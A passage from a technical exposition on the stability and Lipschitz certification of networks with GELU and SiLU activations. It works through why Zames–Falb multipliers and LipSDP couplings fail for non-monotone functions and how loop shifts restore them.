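We set a = xₖ and b = xₖ₋ᵢ, then sum over all k. The right side becomes ΣF(xₖ) − ΣF(xₖ₋ᵢ), which is zero because both sums contain the same terms. This leaves the inequality.

To bring in the multiplier, weight the inequality for each shift by hᵢ and add. Writing Mx for the filtered sequence,

Σ (Mx)ₖφ(xₖ) ≥ (1 − Σhᵢ) Σ xₖφ(xₖ) ≥ 0.

The upper slope limit enters through a change of variable. If φ has slopes in [0, β], then φ(x) and x − φ(x)/β are both nondecreasing in x. Their values are therefore in the same order, and the inequality still holds with x − φ(x)/β in place of x. In a loop with no outside signal, x − φ(x)/β equals −(G + 1/β)φ(x). The inequality then makes a certain sum at most zero, but the frequency condition makes it positive unless φ(x) is zero at all times. The loop therefore cannot sustain a nonzero finite-energy signal. The full theorem extends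 the argument to loops with outside signals.

### Two inputs that break the inequality

Let the input to GELU alternate between −2 and −0.75. The outputs are about −0.0455 and −0.1700, so the larger input produces the smaller output. Over one period the unshifted sum is

(−2)(−0.0455) + (−0.75)(−0.1700) ≈ 0.218.

Shifting the inputs by one step swaps the partners, and the sum becomes

(−2)(−0.1700) + (−0.75)(−0.0455) ≈ 0.374.

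The shifted sum is larger, which violates the inequality. The violation doesn't require a repeating signal. If the input is −2 at one step, −0.75 at the next and zero at all other times, the unshifted sum is still 0.218 and the sum with a one-step delay is 0.340.

Every non-monotone function has such a pair. Khong and Su (2020), in *On the Necessity and Sufficiency of the Zames-Falb Multipliers for Bounded Operators*, prove that a memoryless, time-invariant function satisfies the continuous-time inequality for all shifts exactly when it never decreases. Suppose x₁ < x₂ but φ(x₁) > φ(x₂). Then (x₂ − x₁)(φ(x₁) − φ(x₂)) is positive, and expanding it gives

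x₂φ(x₁) + x₁φ(x₂) > x₁φ(x₁) + x₂φ(x₂).

Their test signal switches between x₁ and x₂ so many times that the excess outweighs any effect from the two ends of the signal.

This result does not rule out a multiplier with a small weight for GELU. If M delays by one step with weight h, the alternating signal gives 0.218 − 0.374h per period, which is negative only for h above about 0.58. Replacing −2 with −10, where GELU is practically zero, lowers the unshifted sum to 0.127 and raises the shifted one to 1.700, so h must stay below 0.075. As this input goes to −∞, the permitted weight goes to zero. The same happens for any other shift, and for SiLU, because x·SiLU(x) also vanishes as x goes to −∞. Of all the multipliers in the theorem, only M = 1 is valid for the unmodified functions. With M = 1 the frequency condition becomes the circle criterion, Re(1 + βG) > 0, so the theorem is no stronger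 than that criterion.

### Comparing neurons instead of times

A layer applies the same φ to many inputs at once, so an analyst can compare neurons in the way that the theorem compares times. The multiplier is then a matrix Q. It must be doubly hyperdominant, which means that its off-diagonal entries are at most zero and that each row and each column has a non-negative sum. Vahedi Noori, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *A Complete Set of Quadratic Constraints for Repeated ReLU and Generalizations*, give the constraint for ReLU as a special case of a result for slopes in [0, 1]:

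φ(x)ᵀQ(x − φ(x)) ≥ 0.

Here x is the vector of pre-activations and φ acts on each entry. A diagonal Q only restates the sector constraint for each neuron. The off-diagonal entries add the information that all the neurons share one monotone activation function.

Permutations explain why this set of matrices is the right one. In the simpler constraint xᵀQφ(x) ≥ 0 for monotone φ, we can add an imaginary neuron with input zero without changing the constraint, because φ(0) = 0. We choose its row and column so that every row and column of the enlarged matrix sums to zero. The enlarged matrix is then a positive multiple of I − S, where S has non-negative entries and its rows and columns each sum to 1. By a theorem of Birkhoff, S is a weighted average of permutation matrices. Each permutation pairs every output with a neuron's input, and for monotone φ no such pairing gives a larger sum of products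 than the original one. Averaging over the permutations gives the constraint.

GELU breaks it with the same two numbers. Give two neurons the inputs −2 and −0.75, and let Q have rows (1, −1) and (−1, 1). The left side of the constraint for slopes in [0, 1] is then the product of two differences:

(φ(x₁) − φ(x₂)) · [(x₁ − x₂) − (φ(x₁) − φ(x₂))] ≈ 0.1245 × (−1.3745) ≈ −0.171.

It is easy to use such a Q for a GELU network by mistake, because code written for ReLU or tanh may include these matrices by default. For example, *Stability Analysis of Recurrent Neural Networks by IQC with Copositive Mutipliers* (2022) uses them for recurrent ReLU networks. *On the Necessity and Sufficiency of Discrete-Time O'Shea-Zames-Falb Multipliers* (2021) proves that a function satisfies all of these constraints if and only if it is monotone, so they cannot all hold for GELU. Gyotoku and colleagues state a version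 for slope intervals whose lower limit is zero or negative, which is equivalent to applying the original constraint after a linear shift.

A weaker comparison between neurons needs no shift. Two neurons in a network with inputs xᵢ and xⱼ are two points on the graph of φ, so the line between them is a chord and its slope lies in [α, β]. Fazlyab and colleagues write this as

(φ(xᵢ) − φ(xⱼ) − α(xᵢ − xⱼ))(φ(xᵢ) − φ(xⱼ) − β(xᵢ − xⱼ)) ≤ 0,

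and add it over all pairs of neurons with non-negative weights. The pair may come from different layers, as long as both layers use the same activation. For −2 and −0.75 the chord slope is about −0.0996, which is inside GELU's interval, and the left side is about −0.056, as the constraint requires. No step of the argument involves the sign of α.

When α = 0 and β = 1, the pairwise constraints are a special case of the doubly hyperdominant ones. Vahedi Noori and colleagues show that every symmetric doubly hyperdominant matrix whose rows sum to zero is a non-negative combination of pairwise terms. The pairwise form therefore covers all the symmetric comparisons between neurons, but it misses the asymmetric matrices, which compare three or more neurons in a cycle.

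### A coupling that fails even for ReLU

The pairwise constraint concerns two neurons at a single network input. The original LipSDP theorem assumed that it carries over to the differences between two network inputs, so that two neurons with input differences Δx₁, Δx₂ and output differences Δφ₁, Δφ₂ would satisfy

2(Δφ₁ − Δφ₂)[(Δx₁ − Δx₂) − (Δφ₁ − Δφ₂)] ≥ 0

for slopes in [0, 1]. In the ReLU counterexample of Pauli and colleagues, one neuron moves from −1.5 to 0 and the other from 0 to 1. The input differences are 1.5 and 1, while the output differences are 0 and 1, so the left side is 2 × (−1) × (0.5 + 1) = −3. (The paper prints −2 for the same data, but the sign is what matters.)

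Both neurons use the function φ, but the function that maps Δx to Δφ depends on where each neuron starts, so it differs between them. Here the neuron with the larger input change moves along the flat part of ReLU and the other moves along the steep part, so the larger input change produces the smaller output change. The points (Δx₁, Δφ₁) and (Δx₂, Δφ₂) are therefore not the endpoints of a chord of a single curve.

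The false constraint can lead a solver to certify a Lipschitz bound that is too small, as their tanh example shows. The network is tanh(x + 1) − tanh(x − 1) − 0.5, which resembles a cosine near zero and has slope 0.93 at x = −1. Both hidden neurons receive −x plus a bias, so their input differences are always equal. The coupled multiplier depends only on the gap between those differences, which is zero, so the LMI is feasible for any Lipschitz bound, however small.

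A valid way to couple neurons incrementally does exist for ReLU. Vahedi Noori and colleagues prove that

(Δx₁ − Δx₂)² + 2Δφ₁Δφ₂ ≥ 0.

If Δx₁ and Δx₂ have the same sign, so do the output differences, and both terms are non-negative. If they have opposite signs, the slope limit of 1 gives Δφ₁Δφ₂ ≥ Δx₁Δx₂, and the left side is at least Δx₁² + Δx₂². Both steps require only that the slopes lie in [0, 1]. In a small example, the full set of incremental constraints for ReLU gave a better Lipschitz bound than the standard LipSDP constraints. Studying such examples led to this new inequality.

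This constraint is correct for ReLU but fails for GELU, whose slope is negative for some inputs. Suppose one neuron's input moves from −2 to −1 and the other's from 2 to 3. Both input differences are 1, so the squared term is zero. The output differences are about −0.113 and 1.041, and the left side is about −0.236. An analyst moving code from ReLU to GELU must therefore remove this coupling as well as the original LipSDP one.

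### What the sector still proves

GELU and SiLU lie in the sector [0, 1], so they satisfy xφ(x) ≥ 0 and |φ(x)| ≤ |x|. The circle criterion needs no other property of the activation. For negative feedback and a stable G, the loop is stable if Re(1 + G(z)) > 0 at all frequencies. This condition is slightly less restrictive than the one obtained from the slope interval, whose upper limit is above 1 for both functions.

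The Popov criterion, which applies in continuous time, also needs only the sector, and it adds information about how the signal changes over time. By the chain rule, the integral of φ(x(t))·x′(t) from time 0 to time T equals F(x(T)) − F(x(0)), with F the same antiderivative as before. For GELU and SiLU, φ(x) has the sign of x, so F is never negative and the integral can't fall below −F(x(0)). The Popov proof needs only this lower bound, not the convexity of F that the Zames–Falb proof requires.

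In discrete time the chain rule is only approximate. The difference

F(xₖ₊₁) − F(xₖ) − φ(xₖ)(xₖ₊₁ − xₖ)

lies between α/2 and β/2 times (xₖ₊₁ − xₖ)². For a monotone function the lower end is zero, but for GELU it is about −0.064. Wang and colleagues accordingly list Popov's test among the continuous-time criteria and give the circle, Tsypkin and Jury–Lee criteria for discrete time. Of these, the circle criterion is the one to use for a recurrent GELU network when only the sector is available.

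Sector tests also bound φ relative to the origin, so they prove convergence only to an equilibrium at zero. If a bias or constant input moves the equilibrium to another point x*, the loop effectively contains φ(x* + u) − φ(x*) instead of φ(u). If φ is monotone with slopes in [0, 1], this shifted function also lies in the sector [0, 1], so the same proof applies. For GELU, however, the shifted function's lower sector bound can be as low as −0.129.

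### A one-state loop with GELU

A system with a single state makes the difference concrete. Let

x⁺ = 0.9x − GELU(x) + d,

where x⁺ is the next value of x and d is a constant input.

With d = 0, the right side is (0.9 − Φ(x))x. The factor in brackets lies between −0.1 and 0.9, because Φ lies between 0 and 1. Each step therefore shrinks |x| by at least 10 per cent, and x converges to zero from every starting point. The circle criterion also proves this convergence, because the linear part is G(z) = 1/(z − 0.9) and the real part of 1 + G(z) is at least about 0.47 on the unit circle.

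The slope interval alone can't prove convergence even at d = 0. Such a proof would have to cover every function that is zero at zero and has slopes in [−0.129, 1.129]. One of these is φ(x) = −0.1x, which turns the loop into x⁺ = x, so the state never moves. No choice of multipliers can prove convergence for a class that contains this function. The loop does converge with GELU at d = 0, but proving it requires adding the sector constraint, which excludes −0.1x. Gyotoku and colleagues give a systematic way to find such counterexamples for slopes in [0, 1]. When their LMI has no solution, they solve its dual. If the dual solution has rank one and satisfies a sign condition, they can read off a function in the class and a non-zero equilibrium of the resulting loop.

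When d varies, the difference between two trajectories with the same d is multiplied at each step by 0.9 minus a chord slope of GELU. This factor lies between about −0.229 and 1.029. Since it can exceed 1, the slope-based proof that all trajectories converge to each other fails. For ReLU, the factor would lie between −0.1 and 0.9, and the proof would work for every d.

The failure here reflects instability in the real system rather than a loose relaxation. An equilibrium at x requires d = 0.1x + GELU(x), so d ≈ −0.2526 at x = −√2, where GELU decreases fastest. The slope of the map there is 0.9 + 0.1289 ≈ 1.029, so a small displacement from −√2 grows by almost 3 per cent per step and the equilibrium is unstable.

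The same value of d allows two more equilibria, near −2.254 and −0.844. The map has slopes of about 0.959 and 0.937 there, so both are stable. Two starting points on either side of −√2, however close together, end up about 1.41 apart. This happens only for d between roughly −0.2593 and −0.2445. Outside that range, the loop has a single equilibrium.

| | d = 0 | d ≈ −0.2526 |
|---|---|---|
| Equilibria | 0 | −2.254, −1.414, −0.844 |
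| Slope of the map there | 0.4 | 0.959, 1.029, 0.937 |
| Sector [0, 1] measured from zero | proves convergence to 0 | doesn't apply |
| Slope interval [−0.129, 1.129] | proves nothing | proves nothing, correctly |
| Wrong interval [0, 1.129] | proves convergence, which is true | proves convergence to a single point, which is false |

The last row shows the practical danger of keeping GELU's upper limit but setting the lower one to zero. An analyst who did this would put the factor between −0.229 and 0.9, and the proof would then appear to show that all trajectories converge to one another for every d, including those that actually separate.

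### Functions between two monotone bounds

Control theorists have looked for multipliers that tolerate a limited loss of monotonicity. In *Multipliers for nonlinearities with monotone bounds*, Heath, Carrasco and Altshuller (2020) assume that φ lies between two monotone functions. At every input, all three functions are on the same side of zero, with the inner bound no further from zero than φ and the outer bound no closer. The paper also assumes that the outer bound is at most A times the inner one in magnitude, for some finite A ≥ 1. A monotone function can serve as both of its own bounds, which gives A = 1. If A is above 1, the paper calls the function quasi-monotone.

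Their version of the core inequality is

Σ xₖ₋ᵢφ(xₖ) ≤ A Σ xₖφ(xₖ).

We can prove this by bounding each product xₖ₋ᵢφ(xₖ) in the sum on the left. If its factors have opposite signs, the product only lowers the sum, so we can drop it. If they have the same sign, we replace φ by the outer bound and then by A times the inner bound, and neither step makes the product smaller. The inner bound is monotone, so the original inequality applies to it and removes the shift. Finally, we replace the inner bound by φ, which can only increase the sum.

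The multiplier condition Σhᵢ < 1 then becomes A·Σhᵢ < 1. Heath and colleagues also allow negative weights, which need a pair of odd bounds and a second ratio B. Negative weights are of little use for GELU because its output is 1.95 at x = 2 but only −0.046 at x = −2, so B is already about 43 for inputs between −2 and 2.

Weakened multipliers can still prove stability where the circle criterion fails. In one example, a resonant system with a time delay is in a loop with a function that is flat near zero and otherwise lies between lines of slope 0.5 and 0.6. The circle criterion fails for this loop. After a standard rearrangement, the ratio is 1.5, so the weights may total almost 2/3, and a multiplier with a single delay proves stability. The function may be non-monotone and may even vary with time.

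For GELU and SiLU over all inputs, however, A is infinite. For negative inputs, the inner bound must lie between φ and zero. Since φ approaches zero far to the left, the inner bound does too, and because it can't decrease as the input increases, it must be zero for all negative inputs. The outer bound must go at least as low as the bottom of the dip, which is −0.170 for GELU and −0.278 for SiLU, so it can't be a finite multiple of the inner bound. This agrees with the earlier calculation that every positive weight fails once the input can go far enough to the left.

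Suppose instead that GELU's input never falls below −2. The best inner bound stays at GELU(−2) ≈ −0.0455 until GELU climbs back to that value, and then follows GELU. The best outer bound stays at −0.170 until the bottom of the dip and then follows GELU. The ratio of the outer bound to the inner bound is largest where both are flat, at 0.1700/0.0455 ≈ 3.74. In general, A is the depth of the dip divided by the depth at the lowest permitted input. The table gives A and the largest permitted total weight, 1/A, both rounded in the safe direction.

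| Lowest input | GELU: A | GELU: total weight | SiLU: A | SiLU: total weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 1.08 | 0.92 | 1 | 1 |
| −2 | 3.74 | 0.26 | 1.17 | 0.85 |
| −3 | 42.0 | 0.023 | 1.96 | 0.51 |
| −4 | 1,342 | 0.0007 | 3.88 | 0.25 |

SiLU does far better than GELU because its negative tail returns to zero much more slowly. GELU's tail shrinks so quickly that if inputs can go as low as −3, almost none of the classical multipliers remain valid. SiLU is monotone for inputs above −1.278, so all of them are valid on that range.

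The value 3.74 is probably larger than necessary. An input that alternates between −2 and −0.4 makes the shifted sum about 2.01 times the unshifted one, so the true constant for this range lies somewhere between about 2.01 and 3.74. A better proof could at most double the permitted weight.

These figures also depend on a range that the analyst has to establish separately. In a feedforward network, bounds on the input give bounds on the pre-activations. In a loop, the analyst has to show that the signal stays in the range at all later times, which depends on the loop's own behaviour. This is easy to check for the one-state example. On the interval [−2, 2], 0.9x − GELU(x) stays between about −1.755 and 0.105. If d remains between −0.24 and 1.8, even while varying from step to step, a state that starts in the interval never leaves it. The input to GELU then stays above −2, and multipliers with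 non-negative weights totalling up to 0.26 are valid for that loop.

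## Shifting the activation to make it monotone

Zames–Falb multipliers fail for GELU and SiLU because both functions decrease slightly over part of their input range. Adding a linear term with a small positive slope to the activation cancels the decrease, and subtracting the same term from the linear part of the system leaves the overall system unchanged. Control theorists call this a loop shift.

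The shifted activation is ψ(x) = φ(x) − αx. The shift subtracts α from the slope of every chord, so the slopes of ψ lie in [0, β − α] and ψ is monotone. With the safe limits, GELU gives ψ(x) = GELU(x) + 0.129x, with slopes in [0, 1.258], and SiLU gives ψ(x) = SiLU(x) + 0.1x, with slopes in [0, 1.2]. Rounding α up to −0.1289 for GELU would make ψ non-monotone, since GELU(x) + 0.1289x decreases very slightly near x = −√2.

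Turner assumes throughout his tutorial that the lower slope limit is zero, because a loop shift can make it zero. The shift always works for the function itself, but it also changes the linear system, and the new system may be unstable.

### The same step seen through the antiderivative

The Zames–Falb proof needs the antiderivative F of φ to be convex. GELU's antiderivative is only weakly convex, meaning that it becomes convex when we add a large enough multiple of x². The smallest multiple that works is |α|/2. The derivative of F(x) + (|α|/2)x² is ψ(x), so adding this term to F is the same as shifting φ to make it monotone.

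Applying the tangent inequality to the convex sum and rearranging gives, for any two numbers a and b,

(a − b)φ(a) ≥ F(a) − F(b) − (|α|/2)(a − b)².

Setting a = xₖ and b = xₖ₋ᵢ and summing over time, as in the monotone case, gives

Σ xₖφ(xₖ) ≥ Σ xₖ₋ᵢφ(xₖ) − (|α|/2) Σ (xₖ − xₖ₋ᵢ)².

This is the classical inequality with an allowance that grows with the change in the signal over i steps. GELU therefore nearly satisfies the classical inequality when the signal varies slowly. For the input that alternates between −2 and −0.75, the allowance of 0.202 per period lowers the right side from 0.374 to 0.172. The left side is 0.218, so the new inequality holds.

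### What happens to the linear part

In a loop with negative feedback, x = −Gφ(x). Substituting αx + ψ(x) for φ(x) and collecting the terms in x gives

x = −G̃ψ(x), where G̃ = G/(1 + αG).

The Zames–Falb theorem now applies to G̃ and ψ, with β − α as the upper slope limit. Because 1 + (β − α)G̃ = (1 + βG)/(1 + αG), its frequency condition becomes

Re{M(z)(1 + βG(z))/(1 + αG(z))} > 0 for every complex z with |z| = 1.

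The theorem also requires G̃ to be stable, so the loop must be stable when the line αx replaces the activation. Khong and Su require the same in their continuous-time theorem, which covers lower limits of zero or more. For GELU the line is −0.129x. Its slope is negative, so the linear system must remain stable under a small amount of feedback with the opposite sign.

The one-state loop from the previous section fails this test. Shifting it gives

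x⁺ = 0.9x − GELU(x) + d = 1.029x − ψ(x) + d,

and the linear part is unstable because 1.029 exceeds 1. No choice of multiplier can repair this, which is as it should be, since the real loop has an unstable equilibrium for some d. If the coefficient were 0.8 instead of 0.9, the shifted coefficient would be 0.929 and the theorem would apply.

In state-space form with D = 0 and w = φ(x), the shift replaces A with A + αBC and leaves B and C unchanged. If D is not zero, I − αD must be invertible.

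A feedforward layer has no loop, so it needs no stability condition. The layer becomes

W₁φ(W₀x + b₀) + b₁ = αW₁W₀x + W₁ψ(W₀x + b₀) + αW₁b₀ + b₁.

The new term αW₁W₀x is a skip connection, a linear path that bypasses the activation. In a deeper network, the shift creates such paths around every group of hidden layers.

*A Scalable Approach for Safe and Robust Learning via Lipschitz-Constrained Networks* also shifts the activations throughout a network, but uses the centre of the slope interval rather than its lower limit. The method stacks all the pre-activations into one vector and solves for it by inverting a matrix, which is always invertible because each layer depends only on earlier ones.

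After the shift, the Lipschitz condition is jointly convex in the transformed weights and the inverse multipliers, so training no longer needs a fixed T. However, the transformed weights must still correspond to a real network, and that requirement is not convex. The paper therefore alternates between ordinary training steps and a semidefinite programme, a method that is not guaranteed to reach the best solution.

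### The multipliers in the original variables

An analyst does not have to rebuild the system around ψ. It is enough to write the inequalities for ψ in terms of x and y = φ(x). Define

v = y − αx and u = βx − y.

Here v is ψ(x), and u is a positive multiple of x − ψ(x)/(β − α). Both are nondecreasing in x, so their values are in the same order. The Zames–Falb inequality for finite-energy signals is then

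Σₖ (yₖ − αxₖ)[(βxₖ − yₖ) − Σᵢ hᵢ(βxₖ₋ᵢ − yₖ₋ᵢ)] ≥ 0,

where the weights hᵢ are non-negative and add up to at most 1. The weights no longer have to shrink when the input can go far to the left.

For several neurons at one network input, the inequality is

(y − αx)ᵀQ(βx − y) ≥ 0

for any doubly hyperdominant matrix Q. Gyotoku and colleagues state it for α ≤ 0 ≤ β and credit it to Fetzer and Scherer (2017). To enter it in a solver, use the symmetric block matrix that acts on the stacked vector of x and y:

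- top row: −αβ(Q + Qᵀ) and αQ + βQᵀ
- bottom row: αQᵀ + βQ and −(Q + Qᵀ)

If Q is diagonal, this is the matrix of the ordinary slope constraint.

The pair −2 and −0.75, which broke the original inequalities, now satisfies both. With α = −0.129 and β = 1.129, the values are:

| x | y = GELU(x) | v = y − αx | u = βx − y |
|---|---|---|---|
| −2 | −0.0455 | −0.3035 | −2.2125 |
| −0.75 | −0.1700 | −0.2667 | −0.6768 |

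For a signal that alternates between the two inputs, the sum of uv over one period is 0.852. Delaying u by one step lowers the sum to 0.796. For two neurons and the matrix Q with rows (1, −1) and (−1, 1), the left side of the constraint is the product of the differences in v and u, (−0.0368)(−1.5357) ≈ 0.056. With the original activation, it was −0.171.

Using x and y directly also avoids a technical problem. The classical derivation treats v as a function of u, and this function becomes infinitely steep where the slope of φ reaches β. Heath and colleagues point out that if β is too small, the transformed relation can have several outputs for one input, so v is no longer a function of u. This would happen with the incorrect GELU constant 1.083, because 1.083x − GELU(x) decreases near x = √2.

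The state-space LMI checks the stability requirement automatically. If w = αx, then v is zero and the multiplier term vanishes, so a feasible P must already be an energy function for the loop with the activation replaced by αx. The price appears in the upper-left block, where Gyotoku and colleagues' condition requires

AᵀPA − P − αβCᵀ(Q + Qᵀ)C

to be negative definite. For α = 0 the last term disappears. For α < 0 it is positive semidefinite, so the energy must fall fast enough to offset it even when w = 0.

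### Why diagonal constraints gain nothing

The shift does not tighten LipSDP, which uses a separate multiplier for each neuron. The slope constraint for ψ is

Δv((β − α)Δx − Δv) ≥ 0.

Substituting Δv = Δy − αΔx turns it into

(Δy − αΔx)(βΔx − Δy) ≥ 0,

which is the original constraint.

Shifting the activation also leaves the whole LMI unchanged up to an invertible change of variables. For one hidden layer with input difference Δx and hidden output difference Δh, the shifted network uses Δv = Δh − αW₀Δx instead of Δh. Thus (Δx, Δv) = S(Δx, Δh), where S has rows (I, 0) and (−αW₀, I). If K is the shifted network's LMI matrix for some T and ρ, the original network's matrix for the same T and ρ is SᵀKS. Since S is invertible, one matrix is negative semidefinite exactly when the other is. Both problems therefore allow the same multipliers and certify the same smallest ρ.

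The one-neuron network confirms this. After the shift, the condition on ρ is

ρ ≥ α² + (α + (β − α)t)²/(2t − 1).

At the best multiplier, t ≈ 0.897, the right side is 0.0166 + 1.2580 = 1.2746, which is 1.129² again. The argument extends to a shift by any other slope and to deeper networks, where S is still block triangular with identity blocks on its diagonal. If a method with diagonal multipliers gives a tighter bound after a loop shift, the improvement must come from another change, such as better slope limits or different trained weights.

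### Where the shift does help

The shift is useful when the proof compares values of the same activation at different inputs. Filters over time do this in a feedback loop. Consider

xₖ₊₁ = 1.615xₖ − 0.727xₖ₋₁ − 1.431GELU(xₖ) + 0.644GELU(xₖ₋₁) + d.

Up to rounding, the ratio (1 + βG)/(1 + αG) for this loop is z²/(z − 0.9)². The circle criterion for the slope interval (the case M = 1) fails because the real part of this ratio is about −3.3 at the frequency ω where cos ω = 0.9. The circle criterion for GELU's sector [0, 1] also fails, because Re(1 + G) is about −0.07 where cos ω = 0.45.

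The multiplier M(z) = 1 − 0.9z⁻¹ cancels one factor and leaves z/(z − 0.9), whose real part is at least 0.52. The shifted linear part is stable, with both poles close to 0.9, so the theorem applies. It also applies around any equilibrium, because moving the origin to another point on the graph of ψ does not change the slopes of ψ. The loop has exactly one equilibrium for each constant d, and the proof shows that every trajectory converges to it.

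Coupled multipliers also help when the analysis compares a varying input with a fixed one. *Local Lipschitz Constant Computation of ReLU-FNNs* (Ebihara, Dai and colleagues, 2023) bounds how far a network's output can move from its value at a chosen input. The chosen input and its output are constants in the LMI, so the constraints describe the neurons at only one unknown input, where doubly hyperdominant matrices are valid. The paper applies these matrices to ReLU, but its starting lemma allows a negative lower limit, so the block matrix above can replace the paper's for GELU. The paper's larger class of copositive multipliers does not carry over to GELU, because it relies on ReLU's output being at least zero and at least as large as its input.

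The shift does not rescue the original LipSDP coupling between two neurons' differences, which fails even for monotone functions. It does rescue the valid incremental inequality that Vahedi Noori and colleagues found for ReLU. Since ψ/(β − α) has slopes in [0, 1], their proof gives

(Δx₁ − Δx₂)² + 2(Δy₁ − αΔx₁)(Δy₂ − αΔx₂)/(β − α)² ≥ 0.

The earlier counterexample moved the input of one GELU neuron from −2 to −1 and that of another from 2 to 3. With the shifted activation, the left side of the inequality is about 0.023 instead of −0.236. Unlike the coupled multipliers at a single input, this inequality can be used for a global Lipschitz bound.

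### Shifting to the centre instead

Subtracting the line x/2 from the activation φ leaves g, the rounded V from the first section, which has Lipschitz constant r, so φ(x) = x/2 + g(x). *Loop-μP* (2026), a paper on scaling transformers that reuse their layers, writes GELU and SiLU in this form. The slope of g is an odd function, so it averages to zero over inputs distributed symmetrically about zero, and the mean slope of φ is ½.

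This form suits the small-gain theorem, which proves a loop stable when its two parts are stable and the product of their gains is below 1. The linear part becomes G/(1 + G/2), which must be stable, and the condition is

r|G(z)/(1 + G(z)/2)| < 1 for |z| = 1.

Squaring and rearranging the small-gain inequality gives the circle criterion for the slope interval, so the small-gain test is exactly as strong as the test with multiplier M = 1.

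For feedforward networks, the centre shift gives bounds that need only matrix norms. Fazlyab, Entesari and colleagues (2023), in *Certified Robustness via Dynamic Margin Maximization and Improved Lipschitz Regularization*, use it in a method called LipLT. For a layer Hx + Gφ(Wx), where G is now a weight matrix, their bound is

‖H + ((α + β)/2)GW‖ + ((β − α)/2)‖G‖‖W‖.

The simpler bound ‖H‖ + β‖G‖‖W‖ does not depend on α. The paper assumes α ≥ 0, but the triangle inequality shows that the new bound is never worse as long as α ≥ −β, which holds for GELU and SiLU. The new bound can be tighter because ‖GW‖ can be much smaller than ‖G‖‖W‖.

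The choice of shift matters here because adding norms discards the relation between the linear path and the remainder. For a single GELU neuron with both weights equal to 1:

| Form | Slopes of the nonlinear part | Linear path | Sum of the two norms |
|---|---|---|---|
| No shift | [−0.129, 1.129] | none | 1.129 |
| Shift to the lower limit | [0, 1.258] | −0.129x | 1.387 |
| Shift to the centre | [−0.629, 0.629] | 0.5x | 1.129 |

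The lower-limit shift makes the order of the outputs explicit, which is necessary for the coupled multipliers, but it is a poor starting point for norm bounds. The centre shift makes only the size of the differences explicit. An analyst who keeps both slope limits and the subtracted line can convert either form into the other, so no information is lost.

Properties that the slope interval doesn't capture have to be carried over separately. GELU's sector [0, 1] becomes [0.129, 1.129] for ψ and [−0.5, 0.5] for g. In the one-state loop with d = 0, this sector constraint proves convergence although the shifted multipliers fail. The slope constraint also omits the fact that g is even.

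The centre is not always the best shift when neurons have different slope limits. *Provable Bounds on the Hessian of Neural Networks* (Sharifi and Fazlyab, 2024) gives a two-neuron example with slope intervals [0.2, 0.8] and [0.6, 0.7]. The bound is 6.22 without a shift, and subtracting the centre of each interval raises it to 6.56. Subtracting half of each upper limit gives 6.09, and the best shift gives 5.96.

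The proof that subtracting β/2 never worsens the bound requires α ≥ 0, but GELU's α is negative. For one GELU neuron, β/2 is 0.5645 and the remainder's Lipschitz constant is 0.6935, so the bound rises from 1.129 to 1.258. One remedy is to subtract a smaller fraction of each neuron's β, with the same fraction for all neurons, small enough that no shift goes past its neuron's centre. The remainder's Lipschitz constant is then β minus the shift, and the proof works again. For GELU's global slope limits, the largest such fraction is about 0.443, which gives the centre shift of ½.

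## Networks and algorithms built for slopes between 0 and 1

In the examples so far, an analyst entered GELU's slope limits in an LMI for a finished network and accepted a looser bound. Some designs instead restrict the weights so that every network in a family has a guaranteed property, and the proof assumes that the activation's slopes lie in [0, 1]. No solver runs afterwards, so a user who replaces ReLU with GELU gets no warning that the proof no longer applies.

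### Networks defined by an equation

An equilibrium network, also called an implicit network, does not compute its output layer by layer. It defines the output z as the solution of

z = φ(Wz + b),

where b includes the contribution of the network's input. If repeated application of the same layer settles down, it settles on such a z. The network is well defined only if the equation has exactly one solution for every b.

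With a single neuron, W is a number w. Writing x = wz + b for the pre-activation turns the equation into

x − wφ(x) = b.

The left side has slope 1 − wφ′(x). If the slopes of φ lie in [0, 1] and w < 1, this slope is always positive, so the left side takes every value exactly once. Large negative weights preserve this property because they only make the left side steeper.

The one-neuron implicit network z = φ(wz + b) has exactly one solution for every b if 1 − wφ′(x) is never negative. For GELU, this requires w to be between −1/0.1289 ≈ −7.76 and 1/1.1289 ≈ 0.886. For SiLU, the range is about −10.02 to 0.909. If w is below 1 but outside the range, a solution still exists for every b, but for some b there are several. With w = 0.95 and b = 0.1764, for example, the GELU network has three solutions, z ≈ 0.37, 1.30 and 3.51.

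The lower limit on w explains why the one-state loop had three equilibria for some constant inputs. At an equilibrium of x⁺ = 0.9x − GELU(x) + d, the state satisfies x = −10·GELU(x) + 10d. This is the same equation with w = −10, which is below GELU's lower limit. With SiLU, the loop would have a single equilibrium for every d, because SiLU's range just includes −10.

Even where the solution is unique, it can be more sensitive to b with GELU than with ReLU. The output changes with b at the rate φ′/(1 − wφ′), which at w = 0.8 is at most 5 for ReLU but reaches about 11.7 for GELU.

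### Equilibrium networks with many neurons

Winston and Kolter (2020), in *Monotone operator equilibrium networks*, guarantee a unique solution by requiring that the symmetric part of I − W be at least mI for some m > 0. They build this into the weights by writing

W = (1 − m)I − AᵀA + B − Bᵀ,

where training can choose A and B freely. Their theorem also requires φ to be the proximal operator of a convex function, which in one dimension means slopes in [0, 1].

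Revay, Wang and Manchester (2020), in *Lipschitz-Bounded Equilibrium Networks*, state the assumption directly: φ is "monotone and slope-restricted in [0,1]". They prove that this is equivalent to Winston and Kolter's assumption, and they relax the condition on the weights. It is enough that some positive diagonal matrix Λ satisfies

2Λ − ΛW − WᵀΛ ≻ 0,

where ≻ 0 means positive definite.

The uniqueness proof uses the slope constraint. Suppose two solutions for the same b differ by Δz. Their pre-activations differ by Δx = WΔz, and slopes in [0, 1] give ΔzᵀΛ(Δx − Δz) ≥ 0. Substituting for Δx gives ΔzᵀΛ(W − I)Δz ≥ 0. The condition on W makes this expression negative unless Δz = 0, so the two solutions are the same.

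With the general slope constraint, the same argument requires

2Λ − (α + β)(ΛW + WᵀΛ) + 2αβWᵀΛW ≻ 0.

For GELU the last term is −0.291WᵀΛW. The inequality also bounds the change in pre-activation by a fixed multiple of the change in b. A continuous map with this property reaches every b, so a solution exists. For one neuron the condition becomes (1 − αw)(1 − βw) > 0, which again gives the range of w from −7.76 to 0.886.

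The extra term matters most for weights that rotate the hidden state. One example is a two-neuron network whose weight matrix W has rows (0, s) and (−s, 0). The symmetric part of W is zero, so Winston and Kolter's condition holds for every s. Their parametrisation produces such weights through B, which it does not limit. For GELU, the determinant of the equation's Jacobian is 1 + s²φ′(x₁)φ′(x₂). This is positive where both slopes are near 1, but it can be as low as 1 − 0.1455s², which is negative once s exceeds about 2.62. A map whose Jacobian determinant takes both signs cannot be one-to-one. With s = 3 and biases 1.748 and 2.495, the network has three solutions, whose first pre-activations are about 1.24, 1.41 and 1.67.

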